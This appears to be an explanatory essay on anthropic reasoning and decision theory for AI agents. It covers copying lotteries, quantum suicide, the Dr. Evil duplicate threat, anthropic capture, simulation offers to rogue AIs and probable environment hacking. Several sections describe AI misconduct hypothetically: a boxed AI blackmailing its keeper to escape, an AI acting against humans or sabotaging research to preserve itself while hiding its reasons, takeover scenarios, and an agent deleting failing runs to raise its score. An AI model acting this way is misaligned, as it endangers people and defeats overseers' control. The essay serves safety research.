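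Bostrom adds that reasoning from probabilities always misleads some people. If 90 of 100 prisoners are in blue cells and every prisoner bets on blue, 90 win and ten lose. This defends SSA as a general rule, but it helps little when building an agent that can copy itself. Such an agent decides whether to create a billion copies before any of them exist, so it is always in the unusual position where the rule fails. Bostrom finds the advice to Adam "deeply counterintuitive", and it was one of his reasons for letting the reference class vary.

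Whether an agent acts on the belief depends on its decision rule. An EDT agent would adopt the UN++ plan if the bursts were bad enough, because adopting it would be good news about the bursts. A CDT agent would normally reject the plan, because it has no effect on distant stars. Bostrom notes an exception, which is that some theories would count a long enough run of coincidences as causation. On those theories, a CDT government would have reason to do whatever it expected to do, whether that was adopting the plan or rejecting it.

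### Winning the lottery with temporary copies

*The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes an agent that creates copies of itself if it succeeds, whereas Adam threatens to create people if he fails. The agent is a conscious program with a one-in-a-billion lottery ticket. A quantum event decides the draw, so if every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, the ticket wins in one of them. The program suspends itself before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the program, wakes them for ten seconds so that they experience winning, and merges them back into one. If the ticket loses, the program wakes up without being copied.

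Suppose that each copy adds equally to what the program should expect to experience. Winning then has a weight of one-billionth times a trillion, or 1,000, while losing has a weight of almost exactly 1. The program should be 99.9% confident that it will see a screen announcing that it has won. When the copies merge, the program can't detect the drop in the number of processors, so it seems to go on as a lottery winner, and ten seconds of computing appear to have secured the jackpot.

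Yudkowsky was unwilling to accept this, but found that every alternative had a cost:

| Answer | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| The trick works. | The idea that what you will experience follows the ordinary odds |
| Expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. Bostrom suggested this. | The usual rule for combining probabilities, since anyone who has won after five seconds will still have won after fifteen |
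| No future person is specially you. | Selfishness, since you would have no more reason to fear jumping off a cliff than a stranger would |
| A trillion identical copies count no more than one. | A reason for thinking you are not a Boltzmann brain |
| Copying divides the weight of an experience, as quantum branching does. | Nothing obvious, but nobody knows what rule would do this for computers |

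The fourth answer may not stop the trick, because each of the trillion copies could look at a slightly different scene while awake, so that they were not identical, and then forget the difference before merging. The fifth answer is attractive because a quantum branch that splits into a trillion branches keeps the same total weight, which rules out the trick. But an operator can add or remove processors at will, and it is unclear what would keep the copies' total weight fixed.

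Katja Grace replied that the puzzle confuses what the program should expect before the draw with what a copy should believe afterwards. Suppose the chance of winning is 1/2, and a win leads to four copies while a loss leads to one. A copy that wakes up without knowing the result should be 80% confident that it won, because four of the five possible copies are winners. Before the draw, the original should still expect to win with a probability of 1/2. If the original continues as just one copy, each of the four winning copies has a 1/8 chance of being that one, and these chances add up to 1/2. Grace compares this to families. You are more likely to have come from a large family than a small one, but that doesn't imply that you will have many children.

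This removes the contradiction between the two beliefs, but the copies can still make choices that the original would have forbidden, as Armstrong found in his own reply, *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011). He tested his intuitions by asking which trades of chocolate he would accept, using a one-in-a-million lottery and a trillion copies. Before the draw, he would not give up one bar to get two if he won. After the copying, but before he learned the result, under SIA he would put the odds that he had won at a million to one, so the same trade would look like an almost certain gain of one bar. He would therefore pay before the draw to stop his later self from trading, and someone could charge him for this every time.

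A commenter thought this was no worse than amnesia. Someone who knows they will briefly forget an important fact may sensibly pay to protect themselves from a bad choice, and the loss is limited. Armstrong agreed with another commenter that people can usually notice and fix such losses. He worried more about an AI, which might lose repeatedly or fix the problem in a way its builders could not predict.

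### Deleting the losers

Quantum suicide is the lottery trick with deletion instead of copying. A program buys a ticket in a quantum lottery and arranges for its computer to erase the program in every branch where it loses, so every remaining version has won. If the program expects only what some later version of it will experience, it expects to win.

The argument relies on the fact that nobody experiences being deleted, but a program that won't notice its deletion still ceases to exist in nearly every branch. Survivors' memories are also unreliable evidence of the odds. Suppose an operator repeatedly tosses a fair coin, shows the program each result, and deletes the program if the coin lands heads. A version that survives ten rounds remembers ten tails, but before each toss it should still have expected a 50% chance of seeing heads.

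An agent's goals can also give it a reason to use the trick. Armstrong described his intuitions as a wish to maximise the average welfare of his future copies. A commenter pointed out that an agent with this goal should spend all its money on lottery tickets and destroy itself wherever it loses, and took this as proof that the goal was wrong. Armstrong replied that this depends on how the agent values a universe with no copies of it, where there is no welfare to average. An agent that wants to finish a task has no reason to use the trick, because deleting itself leaves the task unfinished. But if designers score an agent by the average result of the runs that finish, it can raise its score by deleting the runs that are going badly, even if it has no beliefs about quantum mechanics.

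### When more observers make a theory likelier

Adam's method does not work under SIA. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, the physicist Ken Olum argues that people should treat possible observers the same as actual ones. On this view, you are more likely to exist if humanity lasts a long time. With Bostrom's numbers, the larger population makes your existence a thousand times more likely, which exactly cancels the thousandfold shift in the Doomsday argument and leaves the probability of the smaller total at 5%. For the same reason, Adam's credence that the deer will appear stays at one in a million.

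An SIA agent can still be misled after any copying would have happened. Suppose it guesses a six-digit code and then enters a sealed room. If the guess was right, a machine makes enough copies of the agent, in identical rooms, to bring the total to a trillion. Before entering, the agent thinks its guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so it has no reason to seek out the machine. Once in the room, it believes the odds are a million to one that it guessed correctly. If this happened a million times, the guess would be wrong about 999,999 times, each time leaving a single agent who wrongly believes it was right. Most agents with this belief would still be right, because the one expected success would produce a trillion of them.

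Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment called the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists plan an experiment to decide between two equally well-supported theories of the cosmos, one of which predicts a trillion times more observers. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them to cancel it because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. Even if they run it and the result favours the smaller cosmos by a million to one, the philosopher will still favour the larger by a million to one.

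Armstrong points out that this works only if the extra observers could be in the philosopher's own position. If each theory allowed for exactly one such philosopher, SIA would leave the odds even. This limits the objection, but someone can easily invent a theory in which the extra observers could be in that position.

That possibility leads to a version of Pascal's mugging. In the usual version, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems worth handing the wallet over. Under SIA, the stranger's story can itself become more probable if it includes many beings in the agent's situation. Suppose a salesman offers an agent a $5 device that works only if a certain crank theory is true. The agent initially gives the theory a chance of one in 10²⁰. The salesman then adds that, if the theory is true, there are 10³⁰ beings in exactly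 the agent's situation. If this addition doesn't make the theory much less plausible, and the alternative is that the agent is alone, under SIA the odds are now ten billion to one in favour of the theory. The salesman can easily raise those odds by naming a bigger number.

Defenders of SIA reply that ordinary expected-value reasoning also has trouble with promises of enormous rewards, so this kind of problem isn't unique to SIA. A common remedy is to limit how much an agent values any outcome, so that no promised reward can outweigh everything else. This doesn't help in the salesman's case, because the number changes the agent's beliefs, not how much it values the outcome. The agent would buy the device even if all it wanted was a working $5 device.

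If an agent that uses SIA assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like it, it will be certain that it lives in one. SIA then gives the agent no clear way to choose between two theories that both predict infinitely many such observers.

### From what to believe to what to care about

Wei Dai analyzes the presumptuous philosopher problem with UDT, so the agent doesn't estimate how likely it is to exist. In his version, the experiment costs $1. If the physicists skip it and assume that the larger cosmos is real, they save the dollar, but if they are wrong, they will build a power plant that explodes and kills someone. The UDT agent gives each theory a probability of 1/2 and chooses for everyone in its position. In the larger cosmos, a trillion times as many agents face this choice, so a policy of skipping the experiment saves a trillion dollars, one dollar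 per person, for every death it causes.

Whether to skip the experiment is now a moral question, similar to Yudkowsky's question of whether torturing one person is worse than putting a speck of dust in the eyes of a vast number of people. Someone who adds up small benefits will skip it, as the presumptuous philosopher would, while someone who refuses to trade a life for any number of dollars will run it. Dai was unsure whether people should adjust their values to fit their intuitions about probability or the other way round.

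Armstrong's anthropic decision theory gives similar results. A selfish philosopher bets on the two theories at even odds, because he gains only his own payout, however many other philosophers there are. A philosopher who cares about everyone's total welfare accepts odds of a trillion to one if the number of philosophers grows with the cosmos, because a trillion times as many philosophers collect the payout in the larger cosmos.

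An agent that cares about average welfare can look as if it accepts the Doomsday argument. Suppose it thinks humanity has an even chance of surviving, and that 200 trillion people will live if humanity survives but only 200 billion if it doesn't. It can choose between a ticket that pays $1 if humanity survives and one that pays $1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. It values the coin ticket about 500 times as highly, because only that ticket can pay if humanity dies out, and a dollar raises the average a thousand times more in the smaller population. Someone watching its bets might conclude that it expected humanity to die out.

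Critics complain that UDT hides the problem instead of solving it. One argued on LessWrong that if you took part in many copying experiments, you would see some results more often than others, and that this frequency can't depend on what you care about. Dai replied with an example in which the frequency is a bad guide to action. In each round, a computer makes two copies of a subject, and all three guess whether they are the original. Each then learns the answer, and every correct guess earns a cake for a new copy of the guesser. The computer then deletes everyone except the original. The survivor remembers being the original every time, yet guessing "copy" earns twice as many cakes as guessing "original". The critic called the deletions cheating, since only a third of those who learned the answer were originals.

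Dai also acknowledged a gap in UDT, his own approach. In the discussion of *The Anthropic Trilemma*, he asked whether someone who expects to be tortured in an hour should make as many copies of themselves as possible who won't be tortured, to have less reason to expect the torture. UDT gives no answer until the person has decided how much each copy matters, but people's wishes are usually about what they themselves will experience. Twelve years later, he knew of no significant progress on the puzzle. The gap matters for AI agents because their builders would have to specify how much copies count or let training determine it.

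### If an AI applied the Doomsday argument to itself

One writer has speculated in online forums about what an AI would do if it accepted the Doomsday argument about AIs, as a prompt for discussion rather than a forecast. Under SSA, an agent should be 95% confident that it is not among the first 5% of its reference class. An AI whose reference class included only AIs would therefore be 95% confident that the total number of AIs ever to exist will be at most 20 times the number so far. If the total kept doubling, it would pass that limit in less than five doublings, so the AI would expect AI development to stop soon.

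In this speculation, an AI that wanted to survive might conclude that people were about to shut AIs down, and act against them first. It might also try to prevent the creation of other AIs, believing that each new one used up part of a limited total. This is Adam's mistake in reverse, because the AI would hope to postpone the end by keeping the number of observers low. The plan would appeal less to an AI that counted moments of experience rather than observers, since its own long life would also use up the total.

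An AI that wanted to help people could also become dangerous if it counted humans and AIs together. As the number of AIs grew, it would come to expect human extinction within a few years. It might push for lockdowns or sabotage AI research, and keep its reasons secret because people who didn't count AIs would find them absurd. The writer multiplies eight guesses to get a rough estimate of a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe from an AI that acts to preserve itself in this way, and says the estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

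The writer also considers an AI that uses SIA. It would not expect an early end, but it might conclude that bacteria are conscious, because a world where they are contains far more observers. It might then put their welfare above that of humans. The inference that bacteria are conscious is doubtful even if SIA is correct, because SIA favours worlds with more observers in the agent's own situation, and an AI that can reason about SIA already knows that it is not a bacterium.

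## Threats and offers made through simulated copies of the agent

Other people can also influence an agent by creating copies of it. They give a copy the same experiences as the original, then reward or punish the copy for what it does. If the original cannot tell whether it is the copy, it has a reason to do what they want, even if they have no way to reward or punish the original itself.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

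*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) gave the standard example. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone, tells him in a message that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading the same message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

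The real Dr. Evil is safe from attack, but he should surrender if he thinks he might be Dup, a duplicate who will be tortured unless he surrenders, and is sufficiently afraid of torture. He can't rule this out by remembering his evil childhood, because Dup remembers it too. Elga argues that his credence in being Dup should be exactly 1/2. This follows from a principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence to two centred worlds if they belong to the same possible world and the individuals at their centres cannot tell their situations apart. The principle doesn't imply that you should be 50% confident that you are a brain in a vat, because you would be one only in a different possible world. It applies only once the agent accepts that the other individual exists.

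Elga defends the principle with a story about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. When he wakes, his credence in heads should be 10%, and it should stay there if he learns that he is the original. In a second version, the researchers let only one of the two wake, Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails, and put the other in a coma. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads 10%. Together, these claims imply that in the first version Al should divide both the 10% for heads and the 90% for tails equally between being Al and being the duplicate, so his credence in being Al should be 1/2.

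Elga's argument depends mostly on the coma case. Suppose Al thinks that anyone waking after a duplication should be 90% confident of being the original. In the coma case, heads and tails then get equal weight (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1), so he wakes up 50% confident of heads. Elga rejects this because Al could foresee that whoever woke would find the result reassuring, even if the real Al was in a coma. But someone who thinks that memories deserve some trust even after a duplication could accept the 50% figure, so the argument is unlikely to persuade people who don't already favour even odds of being the original or the duplicate.

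Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that Elga treats ignorance as if it were knowledge of the odds. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot the same probability, but people often have no basis for a precise probability. Suppose Mack rolls a die to choose which of six horses to bet on. Jane knows this and gives a roll of 2 a probability of 1/6, but she has no idea which horse is best. If she then hears that Mack's horse won, she knows that the die landed on 2 only if the second horse won, so she no longer has a precise probability for the die either. Al is in a similar position when he wakes in the coma case, because the coin landed heads only if he is the original. Weatherson would let him treat the possibilities alike by giving each a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8, instead of exactly 1/2.

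Weatherson also shows that indifference can conflict with ordinary odds. Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture him if it lands on 6. On any other roll, Dr. Evil will release Odysseus, make two duplicates of him as he was at the start, and roll again to decide the fate of both. He will keep releasing everyone and making two duplicates of each until he rolls a 6. Odysseus, who might be a duplicate, can reason that the next roll gives him a 1/6 chance of torture. But if the first 6 comes after one, two or three rolls, Dr. Evil tortures 1 of 1, 2 of 3 or 4 of 7 people. The share is always more than half, so indifference seems to put Odysseus's chance of torture above 1/2. Weatherson concludes that anyone who accepts indifference must give up the natural rule that a claim is likely if it is likely for every possible total number of people.

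This is a serious problem for indifference as a general principle, but it does little to help Dr. Evil, who has only one duplicate. Suppose torture would be 100 times as bad for him as destroying the Earth would be good. He should then surrender if his credence in being Dup is above 1/101, or about 1%. Weatherson's entire range of 0.2 to 0.8 is above that threshold, so he should still surrender. The choice would be unclear only if the range extended from below 1/101 to above it.

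A better defence is for Dr. Evil to commit, before the message arrives, to never surrendering. At that point he doesn't care what happens to any duplicates, so this is his best plan. The message works by making him abandon the plan, just as seeing the green walls made the copies abandon theirs. If the force could predict that he would stick to the plan, it would gain nothing by creating Dup.

Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion that Dr. Evil should surrender, because Dr. Evil could have protected himself with duplicates of his own. If he had installed hundreds of brains in vats, each with his experiences and facing torture if it surrendered, he would probably be one of those brains and should not surrender. The force could respond with thousands of brains and Dr. Evil with millions, so the fate of the Earth would depend on who could build more.

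### A boxed AI threatens its keeper

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong reversed the roles and had an AI threaten a person. The AI is confined to a "box", a computer that lets it only exchange text with its keeper. It says that it is simulating a million conscious copies of the keeper and will torture them unless the keeper lets it out. The keeper answers that the copies don't matter. The AI then says that it made them five minutes ago and that they are all having this same conversation. If this is true, and the keeper is equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies, the probability of being the original is only one in 1,000,001.

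Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation* describes a version with a trillion copies, in which those who open the box feel endless euphoria. The article suggests that the keeper's best hope is a policy of ignoring certain kinds of blackmail.

The keeper is in a stronger position than Dr. Evil, because Dr. Evil knows that the message he received is true, while the keeper has only the claim of an AI that wants to get out. The AI also gains nothing by torturing anyone after a refusal, and a simulated keeper cannot release it. The copies are useful to the AI only because the real keeper will probably choose as they do, so an AI that expects the keeper to refuse has no reason to make them.

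One LessWrong commenter answered threats of this kind with "Bring on the torture!", reasoning that a copy who shared the original's aims would gladly suffer to help the original win. Another participant objected that simulated people are as real as anyone else. If so, even a keeper who was certain of being real could cause terrible harm by refusing, because the AI might carry out its threat against a million simulated people.

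### Promising to simulate a rogue AI

Rolf Nelson's 2007 proposal uses the same uncertainty against the AI. People would promise to use any safe superintelligence they built to simulate rogue AIs that might have been built instead. The simulators would let a simulated AI pursue its goal if it spared the people around it, and shut it down if it didn't. People could keep this promise only if they had avoided disaster. Other participants on SL4 recast the plan as a bargain between the safe AI in one possible future and the rogue AI in another.

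Bostrom discussed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and named it anthropic capture. It can happen without any promise or message, as long as the AI thinks it may be in a simulation and guesses what the simulators would reward. Such doubt isn't always a safeguard, since an AI that mistakes the real world for a test may behave recklessly.

The plan works best on an AI with a satiable goal, one that limited resources can achieve fully or almost fully. Suppose a rogue AI wants to finish a long calculation. In the real world, it has a 99% chance of finishing if it turns the Earth into computer hardware and a 98% chance if it spares the Earth. In a simulation, its chance is 98% if it spares the Earth and zero if it doesn't. Sparing the Earth therefore lowers its chance by one percentage point if it is real but raises it by 98 if it is simulated, so it should comply once its credence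 in being simulated is above about 1%. An AI that wants as many digits of pi as possible is harder to persuade. Every extra planet lets it compute more digits, so the simulators would have to offer more than the Earth is worth to it.

Another advantage of a calculation is that it can really be completed inside a simulation, because a physical computer does the work. By contrast, an AI that cares only about real paperclips can reason that any paperclips it makes in a simulation don't count, and that if it isn't in a simulation, it can safely use the Earth to make more. Even a partial preference for real results makes a large difference. If the AI whose goal is the calculation valued a simulated success at a thousandth of a real one, it would comply only if it was at least 91% confident of being in a simulation.

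Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but that the stakes made it worth considering as a last line of defence. His blog, which includes the post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), lists several kinds of AI that the plan would not stop. An AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its builders might program it to assume that its world is real. Nelson considered such AIs irrational in one sense, since AIs in that position would on average achieve more of their goals if they took seriously the possibility that they were in a simulation. But he also listed an AI that defines its goal as something outside any simulation and one whose goals include never giving in to manipulation, and neither of these need be making a mistake. An EDT agent might instead simulate many copies of itself, which would start the same contest over the number of copies that worried Elga.

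Critics also pointed out that nobody could simulate every possible rogue AI, since such AIs could have goals as varied as finding large prime numbers and computing the digits of some obscure constant. A defender replied that the simulators could choose at random from the AIs that people might plausibly have built. An unusual goal would then be rare in simulations but just as rare in reality, so an AI with that goal could still be more likely to be simulated than real.

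### Ten planets for one

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes an offer instead of a threat, with the reward given outside the simulation. A future civilization that has built a safe superintelligence and settled much of the universe would simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulators would reveal themselves and give ten real planets to any AI that takes over its simulated world, prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, leaves the people alone, and rewrites itself so that it will never harm them. An AI that harms people, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has rewritten itself, would get at most a server to run on.

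If an AI values planets in proportion to their number and has credence s that it is being simulated, complying gains it 10s planets on average. It also loses 1 − s planets on average, because it gives up the Earth if it is in the real world. It should therefore comply if 10s is greater than 1 − s, or when s is above 1/11 (about 9%). The offer also appeals to an AI that cares only about real paperclips, because the reward is in real planets.

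The AI has to bind itself early not to harm people on Earth, while it is capable of taking over the world but cannot yet detect a very good simulation. It is then free to conquer the rest of the universe. As it expands, it will become more confident that it is in the real world, since few simulators would model so much space, but by then it will be unable to break its commitment.

Matolcsi would ask for more from an AI that cares only about its own survival. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it hands power to a successor that shares human values. They would give it a 50% chance if it keeps power but spares people, and at most a 25% chance if it harms them unnecessarily. Suppose the AI thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real, and is sure to survive in the real world if it keeps power. Its overall chance of survival is then at most 62.5% if it harms people and 75% if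 it spares them. Handing over power gives it a better chance still if the successor is more than 50% likely to protect it in the real world.

Rewarding AIs that take power and then hand it back could encourage takeovers. Matolcsi therefore says the simulators should also reward a capable AI that chooses not to scheme and lets people change its values. They would save a copy of the AI from before the change, revive it later, and reward it at least as much as an AI that took power and handed it back.

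The offer can influence an AI only if the AI thinks it likely that someone would make it. Matolcsi published the proposal mainly as evidence that someone would, and promised to help pay for the simulations if he lived to see such a future. *Message to Any Future AI* takes a similar approach, addressing AIs directly and arguing that they are probably in a simulation that tests their benevolence. It adds that the simulation may have any number of levels, so an AI that escaped one level could not be sure it had reached the real world.

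### Could the AI tell?

Nate Soares had already argued against plans of this kind in an essay and the discussion below it. One of his objections was that humans with present technology could not fool a superintelligence. Matolcsi agrees, but points out that the simulators would have a superintelligence of their own and the resources of many galaxies. If necessary, they could use a physical planet with fake stars around it.

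Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the real world is the first place an AI will encounter that is large and detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist. Its physical laws are simple, and it contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. An AI could also test its surroundings by making a superhumanly good trade on the stock market. People might make a billion trades in response over the next day, and human operators could not plausibly fake the resulting pattern.

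These are good reasons to expect an AI to recognize a test environment that its developers built. They are weaker reasons to expect it to recognize a simulation run by someone far more capable than the AI. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, notes that such simulators could wait to fill in details until someone looked, instead of modeling every atom. If an observer noticed a mistake, they could edit the observer's memory or restart from an earlier point. Simulators this capable could presumably also fake a billion stock trades.

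Matolcsi further suggests that simulators could tamper with a simulated AI's reasoning so that it underestimates humanity's chance of building safe AI. A real AI that calculated a very low chance would then be unable to trust the result. But an AI that distrusts its own calculations this much also has less reason to trust the calculation that favors complying.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI might worry about simulators more advanced than itself. They object mainly that it would have no particular reason to think these simulators wanted it to spare people. The simulators might want the opposite, or something unrelated to humans, and the Earth's resources would be very useful to an AI at the start of its expansion. In 2001, Hal Finney raised the same objection to Hanson's advice. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of a civilization like ours are among the most likely to simulate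 this moment in history, and that many of them would care what happened to the people in it. This seems a reasonable guess, but the 1/11 threshold applies to the probability of being in a simulation whose makers reward mercy, not the probability of being in any simulation.

### How often humanity wins, and whether the winners pay

Soares also doubted that civilizations like ours succeed often enough to matter. Being 20% confident that humanity will build safe AI doesn't imply that it does so in 20% of the branches of quantum reality, because the outcome might already be almost fixed but unknown. If success required 75 quantum events with even odds to all go well, humanity would succeed in about one branch in 38 billion trillion. The survivors could then hardly get back a single star, even by trading everything they had.

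Matolcsi doesn't think the odds are that bad, and argues that an AI should consider all civilizations roughly like ours, including those whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago, and not only those that diverge from now on. If few of them succeed, the successful ones can run more simulations or spend more resources on each.

Whether extra simulations help depends on how the AI forms its self-locating beliefs. Suppose it thinks 1% of civilizations like ours succeed, and each successful one runs 10,000 simulations. If there are many such civilizations, simulated AIs outnumber real ones by about 100 to 1, so both SSA and SIA make the AI about 99% confident that it is simulated. But suppose there is only one civilization, with a 1% chance of success. Elga's principle no longer applies, because the simulated AIs and the real one belong to different possible worlds. SIA still gives about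 99%, since success would create 10,000 AIs in this position. Under SSA, if the reference class includes only AIs in this position, the AI's credence that it is simulated stays at 1% however many simulations there are.

A CDT agent that uses SSA would therefore refuse ten planets in the case with one civilization and accept only an offer of more than 99. An EDT agent that uses SSA would accept ten if the simulated AIs were copies that shared its goal. It would treat its own compliance as evidence that all 10,000 of them comply and receive planets, much as Beauty counts both of her tickets.

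The scheme also requires successful civilizations to be willing to give up planets, in this example an average of 1,000 for every Earth saved. Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad deal for anyone who only wants to fill as many planets as possible with happy lives. Soares made the related point that one large flourishing universe may be worth more than two small ones. Matolcsi replies that many people would give up a few distant planets to save a world full of people like their friends and children, and that those planets could come from their own share.

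The harder problem is that the winners will already be safe when the time comes to hand over any planets. Rewarding the simulated AIs cannot cause a rogue AI in another possible world to behave better, just as paying $100 in counterfactual mugging cannot cause the coin to have landed tails. Winners who used CDT and cared only about the consequences would keep their planets, and an AI that expected this would ignore the offer. The scheme therefore needs winners who follow a policy like UDT's or who feel bound by an old promise. The scheme is an example of acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do.

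An AI might also lose far more than one planet by sparing people. Its fastest way to expand might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, so sparing people could delay it. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach. Allowing for competition from aliens, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one hundred-millionth of the reachable universe. An offer of one ten-millionth would again be ten times the loss, and he thinks enough people would contribute that much. But if the winners ran 10,000 simulations and owed this amount in each, they would owe a total of one thousandth of everything they had.

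Even an AI that accepted the offer might kill many people first. Matolcsi would deduct planets for each death, but an AI racing to seize power before its rivals may value speed more than ten planets. He considers the argument strong evidence against the view that a takeover would almost certainly cause extinction, but he still regards a takeover as extremely dangerous.

### Refusing to be threatened

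Soares thought a clever AI would refuse to give in to threats, since agents who give in attract more of them. In a 2010 LessWrong discussion, one participant suggested that a rogue AI could do this by rewriting itself, before it first looked at the outside world, so that it could not understand such threats. Anyone who simulated it would then find that it had already committed itself to not giving in.

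Another participant replied that the threat would still work if the simulators intended to shut down defiant AIs whether or not they had rewritten themselves. Suppose that a real AI succeeds with probability P(defy) if it takes the Earth, and that it succeeds with probability P(comply) if it spares the Earth, whether or not it is simulated. An AI that ignores the threat succeeds only if it is real, so rewriting itself is worthwhile only if

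P(defy) × P(real) > P(comply).

With the earlier figures of 99% and 98%, the AI would have to be about 99% confident that it was real. It would have refused at that same threshold without the rewriting, so the rewriting gains it nothing.

The result is different if an AI's decision to rewrite itself affects whether the simulators simulate it. They might decide not to waste computing power on AIs they cannot influence. An AI that had rewritten itself could then be certain that it was real, and the condition would hold whenever taking the Earth improved its chances at all. To prevent this, the simulators would have to commit to simulating AIs they knew would not respond, and then shutting them down. This is the same race to commit first as between the two agents dividing $10, except that neither side can observe what the other has done.

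An AI has less reason to make itself unable to understand offers than threats. If it could not understand Matolcsi's proposal, it would miss the chance of ten planets without escaping any punishment. Matolcsi calls the proposal an offer because most simulated AIs would be glad to have existed and even uncooperative ones could retire to a server. This is less convincing for an AI that cares only about survival, because he would shut it down with a probability of at least 75% if it harmed people. He could answer that it would never have existed without the simulation, but from the AI's point of view the proposal looks much like a threat. An AI that refuses threats but accepts offers therefore needs a way to decide what would have happened otherwise.

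The participant who set out the condition concluded that people should not build an AI that rules out being in a simulation. But an AI that takes the possibility seriously may also respond to strangers who promise to simulate it, including some who want to change what it thinks its goals refer to. Its designers could train it to ignore all such bargains, but then a promise like Nelson's or Matolcsi's would not restrain it if it went rogue.

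## Outsiders who could shape what the agent takes its environment to be

The outsiders in the last section offered the agent a reward or threatened to punish it. But if an agent's goal refers to whatever causes its inputs, an outsider may be able to redirect the agent without doing either.

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* calls this failure "probable environment hacking". Suppose designers want an AI to do what they mean, not just what they type, so they build it to work out who is behind the keystrokes it receives and serve those people's real wishes. The AI comes to believe that a distant superintelligence is running a million simulations of AIs like it, all receiving the same keystrokes. Like the boxed AI's keeper, it then faces odds of a million to one that it is a copy, in which case the superintelligence is behind the keystrokes.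 It may therefore decide to serve the superintelligence's wishes. If it is actually the original, it will use real resources to do so, while still sincerely wanting to obey its programmers.

According to Arbital, this is likely to happen by default if three conditions hold. First, the AI reasons about what causes its inputs. Second, it expects some distant superintelligences to care what happens in our part of the universe and to use a logical decision theory, such as UDT or functional decision theory. Third, changing its beliefs about its surroundings can change what it tries to do.

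The second condition matters because the superintelligence may be too far away to send any signal. A CDT agent would have no reason to go through with the plan, as with the offer of ten planets, but an agent with a logical decision theory would, because it treats its choice as linked to the AI's prediction of that choice. The AI works this out, expects the simulations, and revises its beliefs about where it is. The harm therefore comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence, so an AI that wrongly believed in the simulations could do the same damage even if nobody was running any. An AI that never thought about distant superintelligences would be unaffected, however many simulations were run.

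In the discussion below the article, Christiano said that if an AI makes only a few errors because it thinks it is in a simulation, people can correct them, provided that a few errors can't do serious damage. But an AI that is 99.999% sure it is in one could make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano considered this a failure of learning, because an AI that had been wrong a hundred times should learn that it is not in a simulation. Yudkowsky replied that the belief might be true. Simulating an AI that is not yet very powerful takes little compute. If the AI is good enough at spotting a bluff, the superintelligence will really run the simulations, and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would fail.

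### The universal prior

Christiano made a related argument in a 2016 blog post, starting from an ideal method of prediction. Ray Solomonoff introduced this method in the 1960s. It uses the universal prior, which assigns a probability to every string of bits according to how easily a program can produce it. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula as

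M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with the string x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict the next bit, a reasoner compares the total weight of the programs that continue with 1 to the total weight of those that continue with 0.

Suppose only two programs match the data so far. One is 10 bits long and predicts a 1, and the other is 13 bits long and predicts a 0. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the reasoner gives the 1 a probability of 8/9. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that after a long run of 1s, this method predicts another 1 with near certainty.

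Now suppose that an AI uses the universal prior to predict what its camera will record. One kind of program computes our whole universe from its basic laws and then reads off the camera's data. Such a program needs a "bridge rule" that specifies where the camera is and how to turn the physics there into pixels, and this rule could be very long. Another kind computes a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and write the camera's data somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of certain electrons. With made-up figures, the comparison might look like this:

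| What the program has to specify | Our universe | A universe that simulates ours |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 500 bits | 550 bits |
| Where to find the data and how to read it | 400 bits | 250 bits |
| Total | 900 bits | 800 bits |

The second program is 100 bits shorter, so the AI considers it 2^100 (about 10^30) times as likely. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, uses the same factor in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The shorter program doesn't have to describe the inhabitants or their plans, because they arise as it runs.

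The inhabitants could give accurate predictions for years until the AI trusted their program, then change one prediction at a moment that mattered to them. In Kosoy's example, the AI predicts something wonderful if it replaces itself with a certain other AI, and something horrible if it doesn't. Once it has replaced itself, it is too late to discover that the prediction was false. If a false prediction scares the AI away from an action, the AI may never find out that it was false, because it never takes the action. An AI that only makes forecasts is also at risk, since people may do something irreversible based on its forecasts.

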